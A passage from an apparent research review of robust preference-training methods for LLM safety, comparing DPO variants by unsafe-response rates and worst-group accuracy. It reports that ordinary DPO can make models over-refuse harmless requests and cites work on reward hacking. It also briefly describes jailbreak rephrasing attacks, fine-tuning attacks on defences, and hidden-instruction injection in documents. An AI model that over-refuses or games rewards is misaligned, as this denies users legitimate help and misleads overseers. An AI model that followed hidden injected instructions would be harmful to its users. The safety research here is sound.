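None of the versions protects mainly against its own kind of shift, since none makes its largest gain there. The version that perturbs prompts is the best in every column, and its largest gain comes when nothing has shifted. It seems to work as general regularization, which improves the model whether or not conditions change. The version that guards against changing group proportions, the closest to group DRO, does almost nothing for the worst group when the proportions change.

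Jian and Yang also retested WDPO. On average over their four shifts (the three in the table and all three combined), it raised worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points with Qwen but lowered it by 1.3 points with the 1-billion-weight Llama. It helped the model on which DPO had done worse. Before any shift, DPO's worst-group accuracy was 78% with Qwen and 86% with Llama. Jian and Yang had less reason to tune WDPO than their own method, so it might do better if others tuned it.

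Matching the method to the problem mattered more when they corrupted the training labels. When they swapped preferred and rejected answers at random, rDPO did best, and it is designed to correct for random swaps. When they swapped the pairs with the clearest preferences, their own method did best at high rates of corruption, probably because it penalizes overconfidence.

### Counting harmful responses

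Yang and colleagues trained four models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of answer pairs with safety labels, and tested them on held-out requests from the same dataset and on four other sets of requests. The table shows the percentage of responses that an automated judge classified as unsafe, for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. ShaPO, their method, perturbs the weights most relevant to safety.

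| Method | Same dataset | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench | HH-RLHF | SaladBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.5 | 54.6 | 87.5 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.9 | 53.5 | 93.5 | 69.3 | 75.1 |
| DPO | 26.6 | 14.2 | 41.0 | 23.1 | 31.6 |
| cDPO | 37.9 | 22.4 | 61.0 | 30.3 | 42.5 |
| rDPO | 6.6 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Dr.DPO | 4.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| ShaPO | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
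| ShaPO with a reward model | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

These reductions are large and carry over to requests from other sources, but rDPO, which has no worst-case objective, achieves most of them. It assumes that a fixed share of the labels are wrong at random and adjusts the loss so that it is correct on average. Averaged over the four new sets, its improvement on DPO is 87% of ShaPO's.

#### Pessimism about labels made the model less safe

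cDPO did worse than ordinary DPO on all five sets, and its loss is almost the same as a worst-case one. Jian and Yang derive the worst case for an adversary who may reverse each label with a probability of up to ρ. If m is the margin by which the model favours the annotator's choice, the DPO loss is

ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

Reversing the label changes the loss to ℓ(−m), which equals ℓ(m) + m. The adversary therefore reverses labels only when m is positive, and the worst-case loss is

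ℓ(m) + ρ × max(m, 0).

With ρ = 0.05, this loss is lowest at m = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, where the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 95%, and it rises if the model becomes more confident. For positive margins, cDPO has the same loss because it averages the losses for the original and reversed labels, with weights of 1 − ρ and ρ. Guarding against wrong labels in this way probably stopped the model from becoming confident enough in the safe answers.

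Dr.DPO takes the opposite approach, although its name is short for a distributionally robust version of DPO. Its loss is

−τ ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−ℓᵢ/τ)],

which gives less weight to pairs with high losses, as distributionally optimistic optimization does. So among the methods that adjust for errors in the data, an optimistic one had the best safety results and a pessimistic one had the worst. Yang and colleagues' comparison does not include KLDPO or WDPO, which are also pessimistic.

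Dr.DPO came last of seven methods with both models in Jian and Yang's preference tests. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, it produced about 90% fewer harmful responses than DPO on the four new sets. Preference accuracy can therefore be a very poor guide to safety.

#### What perturbing the weights added

Yang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe responses on the four new sets. These averages are slightly higher than simple averages of the columns above, probably because the larger sets are weighted more heavily.

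| Training | With the DPO loss | With the Dr.DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 28.8 | 3.7 |
| With a reward model | 17.3 | 2.3 |
| With a reward model and perturbed weights | 16.0 | 1.3 |

The full method lowered the rate of harmful responses from 28.8% to 1.3%. Of that 27.5-point drop, 25.1 points came from switching to the Dr.DPO loss, 1.5 from the reward model and 1.0 from perturbing the weights. Few harmful responses remained before the weights were perturbed, and that step cut them by about 40%. Without the other parts, perturbing the selected weights lowered DPO's rate only from 28.8% to 26.3%. Perturbing all the weights lowered it to 26.8%, so choosing the safety-relevant ones made little difference.

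Some of the smallest differences could be due to chance. The HarmBench results come in steps of 0.5%, which implies 200 requests. On that count, the model trained with ShaPO gave one unsafe response and the model trained with Dr.DPO gave four.

DPO may also have had too little training. Yang and colleagues gave all the preference methods the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, and ShaPO's margins grew fastest. Training the 8-billion-weight Llama took 89 minutes with ShaPO and 46 with DPO. A fairer comparison would train DPO for 89 minutes too, or tune its learning rate.

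A further experiment reversed up to 40% of the training labels, and ShaPO with a reward model held up best. But the reward model had learned from unreversed labels, so this version had clean information that most of the others lacked.

### Refusals and general ability

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score in these safety tests. Yang and colleagues argue that their method isn't overly conservative, because it also won more comparisons with reference answers. But those comparisons also measured safety, so a model could win more of them by refusing more. Neither measure shows how often their model refuses harmless requests.

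*Suan* (2026), which tests another preference method on eight models, reports that ordinary methods such as DPO often make models refuse too much and become less useful. Some over-refusal would therefore be likely even without a worst-case objective.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, also warns that the caution of robust DPO can reduce average usefulness. The ability tests show little sign of this so far. In Jian and Yang's tests of the 8-billion-weight Llama, the best setting of their method raised the score for following instructions from 75.4% to 79.6%, and the other five scores changed by at most 1.4 points at any setting. The clearest loss is KLDPO's 8-point drop in reasoning about long stories, but its scores rose on the other five tests. All these models were trained on general preferences, so the results do not show how much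 robust safety training would reduce usefulness.

*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) suggests another rival explanation. It attributes weak safety training to overfitting, and finds that models often learn more from one answer in a pair than from the other. Its method adjusts how strongly training acts on each answer, but does not minimize a worst case. The paper reports better safety with competitive general ability.

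### Reward models, attacks and deployed systems

Robust training against bad reward models has had mixed results. In the experiment by Wang, Liu and Blanchet from the previous section, only the full regret method beat ordinary training, and the margin was small. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* cites a 2024 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title states that combining several reward models can "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

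An early test of adversarial training supports the concern about new kinds of attack. In 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who created HarmBench, trained a 7-billion-weight model against attacks from one automated search. The model resisted that search and similar ones well but was much more vulnerable to attacks that rephrase a request in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues' results on HarmBench do not resolve this concern, because they used a fixed list of requests and did not adapt the attacks to the trained models.

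Later fine-tuning is a separate threat. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that two defences meant to survive it could fail after small changes to the attacker's training settings. In a formula from Yang and colleagues, the distance the weights can move before a model becomes unsafe is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. λ was 9.5 with Dr.DPO and 6.2 with ShaPO, so by this formula the ShaPO model's weights could move about 23% further, if the two models started with the same loss. The formula is an approximation for small changes in the weights, so it may not hold for deliberate tampering.

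At least one major developer has used adversarial training on a deployed model. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks found by an automated search, to help it ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents and emails. This does not show that training against the worst case in a KL ball or Wasserstein ball, or against perturbed weights, would help a deployed model. The experiments with those methods used open models with at most 8 billion weights.

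### How the predictions did

| Prediction | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training helps mainly under shifts like those in training | Contradicted for new data, borne out in an early test of new attacks | Gains carried over to HH-RLHF, and matching the set to the shift made little difference in Jian and Yang's tests |
| Gains are smaller against well-tuned simple methods | Mostly borne out | rDPO achieved most of ShaPO's improvement, and another team's DPO nearly matched KLDPO |
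| Caution causes over-refusal or some loss of ability | Over-refusal untested, broad loss of ability contradicted so far | Safety tests did not penalize refusals, and most ability scores held steady or rose |
| A certificate from training does not bound harm in use | Untested | The experiments did not compare certificates with harm after release |
| Variability falls more reliably than average harm | Untested, with a hint in its favour | Sahu and Wells's margins were smaller for robust versions of REBEL |

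Perturbing prompts seems to have improved the model more generally, whereas the first prediction assumed that worst-case training protects against particular shifts. This broader benefit is harder to attribute to the worst-case objective, because other forms of regularization might have produced it too.

REBEL is an exception to the second prediction, since it gained more from robustness than DPO did. The prediction still needs to be tested against better-balanced safety data, the simple remedy that performed almost as well as group DRO on images.

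The hint about variability comes from the margins in Sahu and Wells's table. The margin falls from 1.5 points for ordinary REBEL to 1.2 for the chi-squared version with the smaller model, and from 1.4 to 1.1 with the larger one. If these margins measure differences between training runs, results varied less with robust training. But the margins are for wins on preference pairs, while the prediction was about the rate of harmful responses.
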